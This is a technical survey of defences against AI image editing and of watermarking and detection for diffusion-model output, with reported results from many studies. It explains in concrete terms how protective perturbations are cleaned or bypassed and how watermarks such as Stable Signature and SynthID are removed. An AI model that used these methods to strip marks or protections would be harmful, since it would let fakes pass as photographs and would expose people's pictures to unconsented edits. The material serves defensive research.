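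A defender has to choose the perturbation before publishing a picture, and an editor can respond at any time afterwards. Once someone has saved a copy, the picture's owner can't improve the protection on that copy. The editor can use a model that didn't exist when the owner protected the picture, clean the picture before editing it, or adapt the autoencoder. The editor needs only one of these to work, and can check the result and try again if it doesn't. Older, unprotected pictures of the same person, or by the same artist, also make imitation easier.

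Protection can fail even when the editor isn't trying to defeat it. Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on artworks protected with Glaze. They didn't try to remove the protection, but they used a standard training program instead of the one Glaze's developers had used. People preferred 30% of the resulting pictures to ones from a model trained on unprotected art. If the protection had no effect, the figure would be 50%. The original evaluation of Glaze implied a figure of at most 10%.

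### Tests of cleaning and adaptation

Hönig and colleagues tested four fairly simple ways of getting round Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They used 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and generated pictures for ten prompts per artist. Five people judged each comparison between one of these generated pictures and one from a model trained on unprotected art. With the most effective cleaning method, the median success rate was above 40% against each tool. The method worked about equally well for contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%), so the results don't depend on the model already knowing a famous style.

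The judges were paid online workers because few artists were willing to take part. Artists might notice differences that these workers missed, although potential customers might miss them too. The protection also varied a lot between artists, and appeared strongest for those whose style the model couldn't copy well even from unprotected pictures. An artist can't easily tell in advance how well a tool will work.

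Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which targets the methods in the study. The update may help protect new pictures, but not copies that people have already downloaded.

Cleaning has since become easier. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, tested whether ordinary image-editing models could remove protections without special training. Their eight case studies covered six schemes, including Mist and several watermarks. In one case study, they fine-tuned a model on Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist and had a classifier identify the style of the pictures it generated. Without cleaning, Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three guesses for 1.3% of the pictures. A specialised cleaning method raised this to 48.2%, and an ordinary editing model raised it to 74.6%. But Van Gogh was the classifier's first guess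 for only 4.1%, so the imitation was far from perfect.

In a smaller test, people compared generated pictures of cats. They found pictures from a model trained on cleaned photographs more convincing than pictures from a model trained on photographs that had never been protected, at least when a closed commercial model had done the cleaning. But only 15 people took part, and they didn't rate pictures from uncleaned, Mist-protected photographs significantly lower in quality than pictures from unprotected ones. The test is therefore better evidence of the quality of the cleaning than of how much protection it removed.

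Pleimling and colleagues also tried to strengthen UnGANable, a scheme that protects faces from an older type of image generator, by including their cleaning model in the calculation of the perturbation. The redesigned protection survived on about three of 17 pictures on which cleaning had always succeeded before. More capable editing models were generally better at removing protection, so the protection on a picture today is likely to become less effective as models improve.

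Peng and colleagues left the pictures alone and adapted the autoencoder. They added small LoRA adapters to it and trained them to reduce

‖D(E(x_p)) − x_p‖²

where x_p is a protected picture and D is the decoder. A protected picture looks almost the same as the original, so an autoencoder that reproduces it accurately must also encode its real content. The attacker therefore doesn't need the original. This brought the latents closer to those of unprotected pictures and substantially weakened all nine protection methods. Someone without the weights can't do this, although they can still clean a picture before uploading it to a service.

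### VOID and the limits of stronger perturbations

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *VOID* that most earlier defences fail because they try to steer the model towards something else. They found that the latents of original and protected pictures still had an average cosine similarity of about 0.65, where 1 means that two latents point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. This is compatible with the finding by Peng and colleagues, because a perturbation can move a latent much further than random noise does and still leave most of the original information intact.

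Editing also adds noise to the latent. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a typical strong edit leaves only about a fifth of the perturbation's initial strength. This only partly explains the failures, because the same step shrinks the photograph's own latent by the same factor. The perturbation disappears sooner than the photograph only to the extent that it consists of fine detail, which noise hides first.

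VOID tries to make the latent meaningless instead of steering it towards a target. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the latent, and Qiu and colleagues found that σ was about eight times as sensitive to small changes in the picture as μ was, on average across five autoencoders. VOID looks for a perturbation that maximises

λ · Σ σ(x + δ) − s(ε_c − ε_∅)

The first part adds up the encoder's spreads, so a high value makes the latent mostly random. In the second part, s is the standard deviation of the difference between the denoiser's predictions with and without a caption. Image generators exaggerate this difference to follow a prompt, and VOID is designed to make it uninformative. VOID also confines the changes to textured areas, where people are less likely to notice them.

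Qiu and colleagues compared VOID with 24 earlier defences on five collections of pictures. Averaged over six kinds of editing and fine-tuning, VOID's FID (higher means more disruption) was 365, compared with 113 for the best earlier defence. VOID typically changed colour values by about 5 out of 255. Protecting a picture took just under four minutes on a data-centre GPU, which is acceptable for a few portraits but slow for a large archive.

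VOID is clearly an improvement, but the evidence is weaker for newer models. Qiu and colleagues calculated the perturbation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested it on FLUX.2 [klein], where the FID was only 87. The two older methods scored 20 and 7, and random noise scored 11. FLUX.2's edits mostly had the wrong colours and distorted content, whereas Stable Diffusion produced pure noise. FLUX.2 has a different autoencoder, which probably explains part of the drop. VOID also relies on σ, which some software ignores, so its effect may vary between editing programs.

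Cleaning and adaptation weaken VOID too. In the main robustness test, seven of the eight countermeasures lowered the FID for one common kind of editing from 299 to between 113 and 205. The lowest score is close to the 121 that the best earlier method achieved on the same task with no countermeasure. The eight countermeasures did not include the general-purpose editing models that Pleimling and colleagues used.

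In a tougher test of VOID, its developers, Qiu and colleagues, retrained both the autoencoder and the denoiser to get past the protection. This took 79 GB of GPU memory and about two hours, and the edited pictures were still badly blurred. The blur is the more encouraging result, because an attacker could easily rent a GPU for two hours. But VOID's developers designed this attack themselves, and other researchers may find a better one.

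### Building the protection into the model

Salman and colleagues recognised in 2023 that a perturbation might not work on future models. They suggested that developers train each new model to fail to edit pictures that people had already protected. This would use a backdoor, usually a security threat, to protect the person in the photograph. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a network that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which here would be the perturbation.

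Zeng, Cao and Lin (2025), in *GuardDoor*, put a version of this idea into practice. To protect a picture, the model's developer runs it once through an ordinary autoencoder, h. The faint trace that this leaves in the pixels serves as the trigger. The developer then fine-tunes the model's own encoder, E, to reduce

‖D(E(x)) − x‖² + α‖E(h(x)) − E(x_target)‖²

The first part keeps ordinary pictures working. The second maps a protected picture, h(x), to the latent of a black image, so the denoiser never receives the photograph's content. The decoder doesn't change. The trigger depends on each picture's content, so it is harder to subtract than a fixed pattern.

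Zeng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 this way on 3,600 faces and artworks and tested it on 400 more. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored the protection from 0 to 10, based on how much the edits differed from edits of unprotected pictures and how bad they looked. EditShield is another perturbation method that distorts the latent. The table gives the score without cleaning and the lowest score under any of five cleaning methods.

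| Method | Without cleaning | Worst result after cleaning | Time to protect a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard (encoder only) | 5.6 | 4.1 | 11.8 seconds |
| EditShield | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.7 seconds |
| GuardDoor | 10.0 | 7.2 | 0.03 seconds |

GuardDoor did better after cleaning than the other two did without cleaning. On faces not included in its training, it scored 9.9 without cleaning and 6.3 in the worst case. It is also fast, because protecting a picture takes a single pass through the autoencoder instead of a separate optimisation.

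Zeng and colleagues created the trigger with Stable Diffusion 2.1's original autoencoder, whose decoder also produces every picture that the original model generates. A GuardDoor model might therefore refuse to edit many ordinary AI-generated pictures too. Anyone can also download that autoencoder and add the trigger to a picture, including one they don't own.

The larger problem is that these cleaning tests left the protected model unchanged. This is realistic for a closed service, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain its encoder.

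### The re-alignment experiment

Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) argue in *Beyond User-Side Defenses* that a developer's protection should prevent misuse of protected pictures, leave ordinary pictures alone, support the protection tools people already use, and resist removal. Their experiment focuses on resistance to removal, testing whether this kind of protection survives retraining.

Kang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a very faint version of Mist, which changes each colour value by at most 2 out of 255. They first "aligned" the autoencoder by training it on 3,602 artworks to turn Mist-protected pictures into high-contrast patterns while treating other pictures normally. An attacker can reverse this by "re-alignment", which repeats the training with the original picture as the target instead of the pattern. The attacker needs pairs of protected and unprotected pictures, but can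 make them from any collection with the public protection tool. In the experiment, the attacker used 73 Monet paintings.

The researchers measured the protection on 100 other artworks. They edited the protected and unprotected versions of each under identical conditions and calculated the LPIPS distance between the results, so a larger distance means stronger protection. They measured fidelity as the PSNR between the altered and original autoencoders' outputs for the same ordinary pictures.

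| Autoencoder | Protection before the attack | Protection after 20 epochs of attack | Fidelity (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with Mist alone | 0.225 | Not tested | Not applicable |
| Aligned | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 |
| Aligned, with short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 |
| Aligned, with long simulated attacks | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 |
| Second run with long simulated attacks | 0.734 | 0.495 | 26.3 |

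Without tamper-resistance training, the protection collapsed almost immediately. The score fell from 0.751 to 0.121 after one epoch, which is a single pass through the attacker's 73 paintings. By the end it was 0.118, well below the 0.225 that Mist achieves on the original model. The attack apparently cancelled some of Mist's own effect as well as what the developer had added, although Kang and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

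To make the protection harder to remove, Kang and colleagues simulated attacks during training, as ResAlign does, and adjusted the weights so that more of the protection survived. Simulations of three to five steps didn't help, because they moved the weights less than a tenth as far as the real attack did. The researchers therefore ran a longer simulated attack once per training epoch and recorded the change, Δ, that it made to the weights θ. They then started the short simulations from θ + Δ, close to the weights a persistent attacker would reach. This method didn't require computing gradients through the long attack.

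An essential part of the training penalises the model if a protected picture comes out too close to the original after a simulated attack. Without this penalty, the protection score after the real attack dropped from 0.622 to 0.161, while fidelity improved by only 0.3 decibels.

A developer that adopted this resistance would give all its users worse pictures to protect people who may not use the model at all. A fidelity of 30.9 decibels means that a typical colour value differs from the original autoencoder's output by about 7 out of 255. At 25.7 decibels the difference is about 13. Part of this difference is a change in appearance rather than a loss of accuracy, but accuracy also falls. Measured against the original artworks, the original autoencoder scored 27.2 decibels and the most resistant version 24.7.

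The attack also makes the resistant model worse at editing. Its fidelity fell to 21.3 decibels after 20 epochs, while the model without tamper-resistance training recovered to 28.4. The attacker therefore gets a model that edits poorly and has incomplete access to protected pictures.

The results also varied between runs. A second run with the same settings scored 0.495 after 20 epochs and 0.424 after 50. Both scores are well above 0.225, but two runs are too few to show how much the results vary by chance. One of the 100 pictures never had any protection, even before the attack. After about 20 epochs, the resistant model stopped producing the intended pattern and produced unstructured texture instead. The attacker still didn't get a usable edit, but the score can't distinguish a working trigger from a damaged model.

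The attack was modest compared with earlier fine-tuning tests. It used 73 pictures and one fixed set of training settings, and it changed only the encoder, although the defence had also altered part of the decoder. Nobody tried to design an attack against this defence specifically. By contrast, the developer's training took about 71 hours on a single high-end gaming card. Kang and colleagues describe their result as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security", and they warn people not to rely on it for pictures they couldn't bear to see edited.

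### Can an attacker get the original autoencoder?

All of these figures assume that the attacker can't get an unprotected copy of the parts the developer changed. Kang and colleagues state this assumption, which is necessary because an attacker could otherwise put the original autoencoder back and remove the protection without any training. They used a public model only as a test case.

The assumption is false for Stable Diffusion 2.1 itself. Its original autoencoder has been public since 2022, and Zeng and colleagues used it to create their trigger. The FLUX.2 autoencoder is public too. If a developer released a protected version of either model now, attackers would have no reason to use it instead of the original files, which people already have.

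The assumption is more plausible for a new model that its developer releases only in protected form. The developer would need a new latent format, since an older autoencoder with the same format could replace the protected one. It would also have to keep the original file private indefinitely, even from partners, and not use it in other products. This conflicts with the common practice of sharing one autoencoder across several models.

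Even keeping the original encoder secret might not be enough. The protected encoder still has to give ordinary pictures normal latents, which outsiders could use to train a compatible replacement. People have already built small replacement encoders for FLUX.2. A replacement trained only on ordinary pictures would probably not learn the hidden response to protected ones. Kang and colleagues leave replacement models out of their experiment because they believe no defence in the weights could withstand them, even in principle. Training a good encoder takes more skill and computing power than swapping a file, but one person could do it and share the result.

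An attacker can also use a different model, because a backdoor in one developer's encoder doesn't affect another developer's model. Built-in protection would therefore make little difference until it was common among good open-weight editors, and even then the older, unprotected ones would still be available. For now, this approach suits closed models better, because their operators control the weights and customers can't replace the encoder.

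### Do perturbations carry over to closed models?

Perturbations calculated on an open-weight model mostly don't work on the leading closed editors. Nasery and colleagues used FLUX.2 [klein] as a proxy to protect pictures with PhotoGuard and two newer methods, one designed to work across models. The protection disrupted edits by the proxy. But when the researchers uploaded the protected pictures to OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok in June 2026, all three services generally produced high-quality edits.

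The test doesn't cover closed models, such as FLUX.2 [pro], that share an autoencoder with an open-weight model. Protection may carry over better to those models, but most people who post a photograph can't know which model someone will use to edit it.

Nasery and colleagues therefore targeted the check for prohibited content that the three services run on an uploaded picture before editing it. MIRAGE adds a perturbation that makes an innocent photograph look prohibited to this check, so the service refuses to edit it whatever the prompt. The researchers didn't have access to the services' filters, so they used a collection of public image-recognition and moderation models. They looked for a perturbation that made the photograph's numerical representation resemble those of prohibited pictures in all the models at once. Different recognition models tend to make similar mistakes, so a perturbation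 that fools many of them has a good chance of fooling an unknown one.

The perturbation made each service refuse to edit more than 88% of the pictures, and GPT-Image refused nearly all of them. Simple processing, such as cropping or compression, left the refusal rate at 72% or higher. A more deliberate attack, cleaning the pictures with an open-weight model first, reduced GPT-Image's refusal rate to about 56%. Another attack, which used public recognition models to reverse the perturbation, lowered the refusal rate for Gemini and Grok to 12.5%, but it also altered the pictures so much that an automated judge no longer recognised the person.

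MIRAGE depends on the operators leaving the weakness in place. They can change their filters without notice, and they may well want to, because a filter that rejects harmless photographs annoys customers. The owner of a protected picture would also have trouble editing it with these services.

MIRAGE also does not stop someone from editing the picture with an open-weight model on their own computer, where the edit does not have to pass a filter. Nasery and colleagues call this the most potent attack on their method. The picture's owner would need to add a separate perturbation against that model's encoder, and the editor could try to remove it.

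## Can pictures made with a released model be recognised?

Pictures made with a released model can often be recognised if nobody has tried to hide their origin. A developer can build in a watermark, a hidden signal that software can later detect in the picture. An investigator can also look for traces that the model's decoder unintentionally leaves. Watermarks give far fewer false alarms than decoder traces, but someone who runs the model at home can avoid the watermark or remove it by further training. Investigators can look for decoder traces without the user's cooperation, though resizing and compression weaken them.

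### Three places for a watermark

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, say a watermark should be both robust and secure. A robust mark survives changes to the picture, and poor robustness lets generated pictures pass as photographs. Security means that only authorised people can add the mark, which guards against forgery.

How easily a home user can avoid a watermark depends mostly on the stage at which it is added. The table uses the three groups from *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024).

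| Where the mark enters | Examples | What a home user needs to do to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The finished picture | SynthID, the mark in the first Stable Diffusion release | Skip the marking step |
| The starting noise | Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading, PRC | Start from ordinary random noise |
| The decoder's weights | Stable Signature | Retrain or replace the decoder |

Google's SynthID marks pictures after they are generated. One trained network makes faint changes to the pixels, and another detects them. This suits a closed service, because customers never receive the unmarked picture. Stable Diffusion's first release also did this, but the marking step ran on the user's own computer. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues point out in *The Stable Signature* (2023) that users could turn it off by disabling a single line of the source code.

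### Hiding a message in the starting noise

A semantic watermark is a pattern in the starting noise. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, describe how one well-studied design, PRC (short for pseudorandom code), works:

1. The software turns a secret key and a message into a string of bits, c, with one bit for each number in the latent. The string looks random to anyone without the key.
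2. It draws ordinary Gaussian noise and keeps the size of each number, but makes the i-th number positive if cᵢ is 1 and negative if cᵢ is 0.
3. The model generates a picture from this noise in the usual way.
4. To check a picture, a detector uses inversion to estimate the starting noise, normally with an empty prompt. It reads off the signs and uses the key to recover the message.

The bit string is redundant enough for the detector to recover the message even if many signs are wrong. In ordinary noise, each number is equally likely to be positive or negative. Without the key, nobody can feasibly distinguish marked noise from ordinary noise, so the mark doesn't make the pictures worse or less varied.

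Tree-Ring, an earlier design, puts a pattern of concentric rings into the noise's Fourier transform, which describes the noise as a sum of waves. The pattern carries no message, and someone with enough marked pictures can learn to recognise it.

A simplified example shows why a rough inversion is enough to detect a mark. Stable Diffusion 1.5's latent has 16,384 numbers. In an unmarked picture, about half of their signs match any given pattern by chance, and the number of matches typically varies by about 64. If inversion recovers only 55% of the signs in a marked picture, there are 819 more matches than expected by chance, or nearly 13 times the typical variation. A detector that looks for one known pattern could almost always distinguish this from a chance match.

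A semantic watermark is present only if the picture starts from marked noise. The weights work equally well with unmarked noise, and a home user controls the code that generates the noise. Semantic watermarks therefore suit closed services, whose operators choose the noise for every customer.

### Stable Signature

Fernandez and colleagues at Meta, Inria and Sorbonne University tried to solve this problem with Stable Signature, a two-stage method for training the watermark into the decoder.

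They first trained two networks together. One hid a 48-bit message in a picture, and the other, the extractor, learned to read the message even after the picture was cropped or compressed. They then discarded the hiding network and kept the extractor fixed.

In the second stage, they chose one bit string, m, and fine-tuned the decoder of a latent diffusion model to reduce

L = L_bits + λ · L_image

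L_bits is low when the extractor reads m from the decoded picture. L_image measures how different that picture looks from the one the original decoder makes from the same latent. This stage uses fewer than 500 pictures and takes about a minute on one GPU. The denoiser doesn't change, so the method also works for editing and other tasks that use the same decoder.

The marked pictures differ from unmarked ones by about 30 decibels, so a typical colour value changes by about 8 out of 255. The decoder learns to put most of the change in textured areas, where people are unlikely to notice it.

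To check a picture, the extractor reads 48 bits and software counts how many match m. In an unmarked picture, each bit matches with a probability of one half, so the chance of at least 41 matches is

Σ C(48, k) / 2⁴⁸, summed from k = 41 to 48

or about three in ten million. This calculation assumes that the extractor's bits behave like independent coin flips on ordinary pictures. Fernandez and colleagues adjusted the extractor to make that approximately true.

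At a stricter threshold, where the formula gives one false alarm in a billion, Stable Signature detected 99% of unaltered pictures. It detected 84% of pictures with nine-tenths cropped away, and 65% of pictures that had been cropped, brightened and JPEG-compressed.

A developer can also give each recipient a decoder with a different bit string and trace a picture to the person who made it. Fernandez and colleagues estimated that with 100,000 recipients, this method could correctly trace 98% of unaltered pictures and 40% of those with the combined edits. But two recipients can average the weights of their decoders, which makes the extracted bits random wherever their strings differ. A public download also normally gives everyone the same file, so the mark could identify the model but not the user.

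Stable Signature was attractive for open-weight models because it had no separate marking step that users could switch off. Anyone who downloaded the model and ran it normally would produce marked pictures.

### Removing the mark from the decoder

Fernandez and colleagues tried to remove their own watermark by fine-tuning the decoder to reproduce ordinary pictures, and found it difficult to remove much of it without damaging the pictures. They used only a pixel-by-pixel loss, which tends to produce blur.

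Hu and colleagues repeated the idea with better losses. They encoded 4,000 unmarked photographs and trained the marked decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to reconstruct them from the latents. Besides the pixel loss, they used the perceptual and adversarial losses that help autoencoders produce sharp pictures. More than 94% of the fine-tuned decoder's pictures passed as unmarked, with little visible loss of quality. The fine-tuning took 14 minutes on one GPU.

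The test used only 100 generated pictures for each version of the attack, but the effect is too large to be due to chance. Up to 66% of the bits still matched, against the 50% expected by chance, so the attack may have left part of the mark behind. A detector that combined many pictures from the same altered model might find it.

A developer could make this harder by withholding the encoder, which the model doesn't need to generate pictures from text. Without the encoder, Hu and colleagues had to search for a suitable latent for each photograph, and the attack took about six days on the same GPU. But users need an encoder to edit photographs and to fine-tune the model, so withholding it would remove much of the reason for publishing the weights.

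The simplest way to avoid the mark is to use another decoder. Fernandez and colleagues showed that passing a marked picture through the original, unmarked autoencoder erases the mark and keeps the picture's quality good. They considered it a strong assumption that an attacker would have the original, since a developer doesn't have to publish it. But they built their test model on a public autoencoder, and Stable Diffusion 2.1's original decoder is public too. Like built-in protection against editing, a marked decoder works only if attackers can't obtain or train an unmarked substitute.

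*Robustness of Watermarking on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) similarly reports that the watermarks it tested withstood direct attempts to evade detection but not attacks based on fine-tuning.

### Marks meant to survive fine-tuning

Some later designs, such as AquaLoRA, put the mark in the denoiser. *GaussMarker* (2025) explains that AquaLoRA does this because the denoiser contains the model's essential knowledge, so someone who has the weights can't simply swap it for another.

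Fine-tuning can also destroy a mark. In *SleeperMark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) took a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 marked with AquaLoRA and trained a LoRA adapter for it on cartoon pictures. The training wasn't designed to remove the mark, but learning the new style interfered with it and made it unreadable in fewer than 100 steps.

SleeperMark avoids this by separating the mark from what the model knows about pictures. Wang and colleagues first train a small network to turn a message into a fixed pattern, δ, which they can add to any latent:

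z_marked = z + δ

They then fine-tune the denoiser so that it adds this pattern only when the prompt begins with a secret trigger. With any other prompt, the model should behave as it did before. The detector encodes a picture and reads the message from its latent, so replacing or retraining the decoder doesn't remove the mark. In the test with cartoon pictures, almost all the message bits were still correct after 1,600 training steps.

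This result is useful to a developer who wants to prove ownership. If the developer suspects that a paid application runs a modified copy of its model, it can send the application prompts with the trigger and check the pictures, without access to the application's weights. *RoMa* (Xie, Min and colleagues, 2025) presents another ownership mark designed to survive fine-tuning.

SleeperMark marks a picture only when the prompt contains its trigger. A user who doesn't know the trigger won't type it, so a fake photograph made with the model has no mark. A mark in every picture could warn the public, but it would be easier to find because an attacker would have plenty of examples to train against.

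*Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) tests a watermark that appears in every picture. After 2,500 steps of gentle LoRA training on 50 unmarked pictures, the detector still read 82% of the watermark's bits correctly in a diffusion model's pictures. More aggressive training reduced this to 70%. The training weakened the watermark considerably, even though it was not intended to remove it.

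LoRA adapters can also carry marks of their own. *AuthenLoRA* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the style and the watermark together so that pictures made with the adapter contain the mark. An artist who sells a style adapter could use this to trace unauthorised copies. It wouldn't help against someone who makes an adapter of a classmate, because the maker has no reason to add a mark.

### Open models and the marks of closed services

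People can also use open-weight models to weaken the watermarks that closed services add. The open model recreates the marked picture with nearly the same content, but small changes in the fine detail can disrupt the mark. The attacker doesn't need the closed model's weights or any knowledge of how its watermark works.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MARKNULL*, tested such an attack on nine watermarks, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the proxy model. Their method searches for a small change to a picture's latent that weakens its statistical link to the estimated starting noise. For the eight watermarks that carried messages, detectors read 99.8% of the message bits correctly before the attack and 53.1% after it, close to the 50% expected by chance. After ordinary blur and JPEG compression, detectors still read more than 90% correctly.

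The average of 53.1% correct bits makes the removal look slightly more complete than it was. Some watermarks had results well below 50%, such as about 42% for Gaussian Shading, which offset high results for others, such as 65% for VINE. But a result below 50% also carries information, because a detector can flip the bits. On average, the eight results were about seven percentage points away from 50% in either direction. The ninth watermark, Tree-Ring, still triggered its detector in 43% of pictures.

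Cao and colleagues used MarkNull to attack SynthID marks on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3. When they asked Google's Gemini whether each picture contained the mark, it found none. Six of seven older attacks also succeeded on every picture, so the weakness isn't specific to MarkNull, though MarkNull preserved picture quality better than those six.

Twenty pictures are a small sample. A method that worked only 86% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding on all 20. The test also relied on a chatbot's answers, because Google hasn't published SynthID's detection code. The test is good evidence that determined people can remove SynthID's mark, but not that they can do it every time.

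Public detectors are more useful to journalists than private ones, but attackers can learn from their answers. Google already lets people check pictures for its SynthID watermark, and Lee and Chang expect this to become normal for other services. They studied a defence for semantic watermarks that multiplies the starting noise by a secret matrix, so that attackers can't tell which small changes would destroy the mark. They showed that an attacker can reconstruct the matrix with enough answers from the detector.

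Lee and Chang's scheme applies a fresh secret transformation to every picture. They prove that an efficient attacker who can submit a batch of queries in advance does almost no better than someone who adds random noise √2 times as strong. The proof doesn't guarantee that the mark survives any amount of noise. The scheme helps only where the operator controls the starting noise, so it can't make a home user's pictures recognisable.

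### Traces of removal

Removing a watermark can itself leave a trace. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) argue in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* that most studies of removal define success too generously, counting an attack as successful if the mark is gone and the picture still looks good. But someone who wants a fake to pass as an ordinary photograph also needs to hide the removal.

Goonatilake and Ateniese tested six removal methods and trained a separate detector for each. Each detector caught at least 99% of the pictures from its method, at a target false alarm rate of 1%. A single detector for all six caught 97.6%. The researchers gave all the pictures the same file format and checked that the detectors weren't relying on metadata or file size.

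They then took 150 pictures from each of five methods and checked whether each picture had lost the mark, stayed close to the original, and escaped the detector. Only one of the 750 met all three conditions.

An attacker can adapt to a known detector. In one experiment, small changes to the pictures fooled the detector 99.97% of the time. But when Goonatilake and Ateniese trained a new detector on the altered pictures, it separated them perfectly from clean ones. This favours the investigator, who can retrain after the attacker has published the picture. With protective perturbations, the editor acts last and has the advantage instead.

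This evidence is limited because each detector learned from many examples of the method it had to recognise. A new method might escape detection until investigators collect examples of it. Goonatilake and Ateniese also prove that, under idealised assumptions, an attacker could remove a mark without leaving a trace by replacing the picture's fine detail with detail drawn from the same distribution as in clean pictures. The traces therefore result from flaws in current methods, and future methods may not leave them.

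Cao and colleagues built a detector for MarkNull, which wasn't one of the six methods. The detector inverts a picture, generates it again from the estimated noise, and measures the difference, which tends to be larger after an attack. It caught more than 90% of the attacked pictures that had carried a SleeperMark watermark. For a faster version of MarkNull, the differences measured for attacked and untouched pictures overlapped more.

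None of this helps with a picture that never had a watermark, such as one made at home with a model that doesn't add one. Such a picture has no traces of watermark removal, so an investigator has to rely on the traces left by the generation process itself.

### Detection by reconstruction error

AEROBLADE, the detection method of Ricker and colleagues, measures how much an autoencoder changes a picture, which is less for generated pictures than for photographs. For a picture x and a set of autoencoders with encoders Eᵢ and decoders Dᵢ, the score is

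Δ(x) = minᵢ d(x, Dᵢ(Eᵢ(x)))

where d is a version of the LPIPS distance. A low score suggests that the picture is generated. The method needs no training and no access to the denoiser.

Ricker and colleagues used three public autoencoders to test 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 pictures from each of seven models. The table gives the average precision for four of the models. A value of 1 means the score separates generated pictures from photographs perfectly, and guessing would give 0.5.

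| Source of the pictures | Stable Diffusion 1 autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder | Kandinsky 2.1 autoencoder | Lowest error of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.991 | 0.722 | 0.552 | 0.978 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.777 | 0.996 | 0.623 | 0.994 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.878 | 0.879 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Midjourney 5.1 | 0.924 | 0.997 | 0.858 | 0.996 |

The last column averaged 0.992 across all seven models. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of photographs, AEROBLADE caught 96% to 99.9% of the generated pictures, depending on the model. A detector trained on 400,000 pictures did slightly better.

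A false-alarm rate of 5% is a serious limitation on a large site. Suppose one upload in a hundred is generated and a detector catches 98% of the generated pictures. Out of 10,000 uploads, it flags 98 generated pictures and 495 genuine photographs, so about five out of six flagged pictures are genuine. A watermark test with one false alarm in a million would flag almost no genuine photographs. Reconstruction error can help an investigator examine a suspicious picture, but it isn't reliable enough to label every picture on a platform.

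Detection also depends on what the picture shows. Autoencoders reproduce a clear sky or a plain wall accurately even in a photograph, so the difference between real and generated pictures is clearest in complicated areas such as foliage. AEROBLADE is therefore less reliable on generated logos than on realistic scenes. It can also map the error across a picture. When Ricker and colleagues filled in part of a photograph with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the new area had visibly lower error than its surroundings. Such a map should reveal an edit only if the editing software has pasted the original pixels back over the rest of the picture.

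### Attributing a picture to a model

The lowest reconstruction error also suggests which autoencoder produced a picture. Ricker and colleagues used this to link Midjourney to Stable Diffusion 2. But the method can't distinguish between models that share an autoencoder, such as Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5. It also usually can't identify the fine-tuned variant or LoRA adapter used to make an abusive picture, because these normally keep the base model's autoencoder.

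The match has to be very close. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, compares a picture v with its autoencoder copy R(v) by feeding both to DINOv3, a general image-recognition network, and calculating

s(v) = −log(1 − cos(φ(v), φ(R(v))))

where φ is the network's internal representation of a picture. A high score means that the copy is almost the same as the original. With the exact decoder, this caught 94% to 100% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.3, 1.4, 2 and XL, at a 5% false-alarm rate. With a nearly identical version of the same decoder, it caught only 7% to 42%. In one example from Stable Diffusion XL, the picture moved three times as far under version 0.9 of the autoencoder as under version 1.0.

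This sensitivity can make attribution precise, but it also makes it easy to miss generated pictures. An investigator needs every published version of every autoencoder, and a user who slightly retrains a decoder may produce pictures that match none of them. Pandey found the matching version for Stable Diffusion XL by trying several on the test pictures, so that result is a little less convincing than the others.

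### Newer models and pictures from the web

There is some evidence that the trace fades as autoencoders improve, as expected. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) reports tests of DDA, a detector trained to recognise this trace, on real photographs that had been passed through an autoencoder but not otherwise edited. DDA detected 99.7% of the photographs passed through Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder and 94.9% for Stable Diffusion XL's, but only 68.2% for the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5's. Part of the drop may be because DDA was trained on older autoencoders.

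Detectors trained on pictures from many generators still do well on some newer models. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes one that scored at least 0.999 out of 1 at telling real pictures from those made by FLUX, Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 3. Its lowest score, 0.856, was for a diffusion model that works directly on pixels and has no autoencoder, which suggests that the detector relies partly on traces left by an autoencoder's decoder. It must also use other clues, because it recognised Imagen 3 and two older generators that probably or certainly lack an autoencoder.

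Such scores can be misleading if the test pictures are unusually clean, or if the real and generated ones differ in some irrelevant way. For example, Chameleon is a collection of real and generated pictures from the web. Pandey found that every real picture in it is exactly 500 pixels wide, compared with only one of the 11,170 generated ones, so a detector could get an almost perfect score by measuring the width.

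To study the trace without relying on generated examples, Pandey trained a detector on 5,000 photographs, along with autoencoder copies and blurred versions of them. The blurred versions trained it not to treat softness alone as a sign of a fake. On a standard collection of pictures from eight generators, it caught 87.5% of the generated ones at a 5% false-alarm rate, slightly more than a detector trained on 162,000 generated pictures.

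Resizing a picture once and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it slightly, reduced the detection rate of Pandey's trained detectors by 19 to 27 percentage points. Social media sites routinely resize and compress uploads. A detector that relies more on a picture's general appearance lost at most 8 points from the same processing, and combining the two types worked better than that detector alone. On the web pictures in Chameleon, the training-free method found no useful signal with any of the autoencoders Pandey tried.

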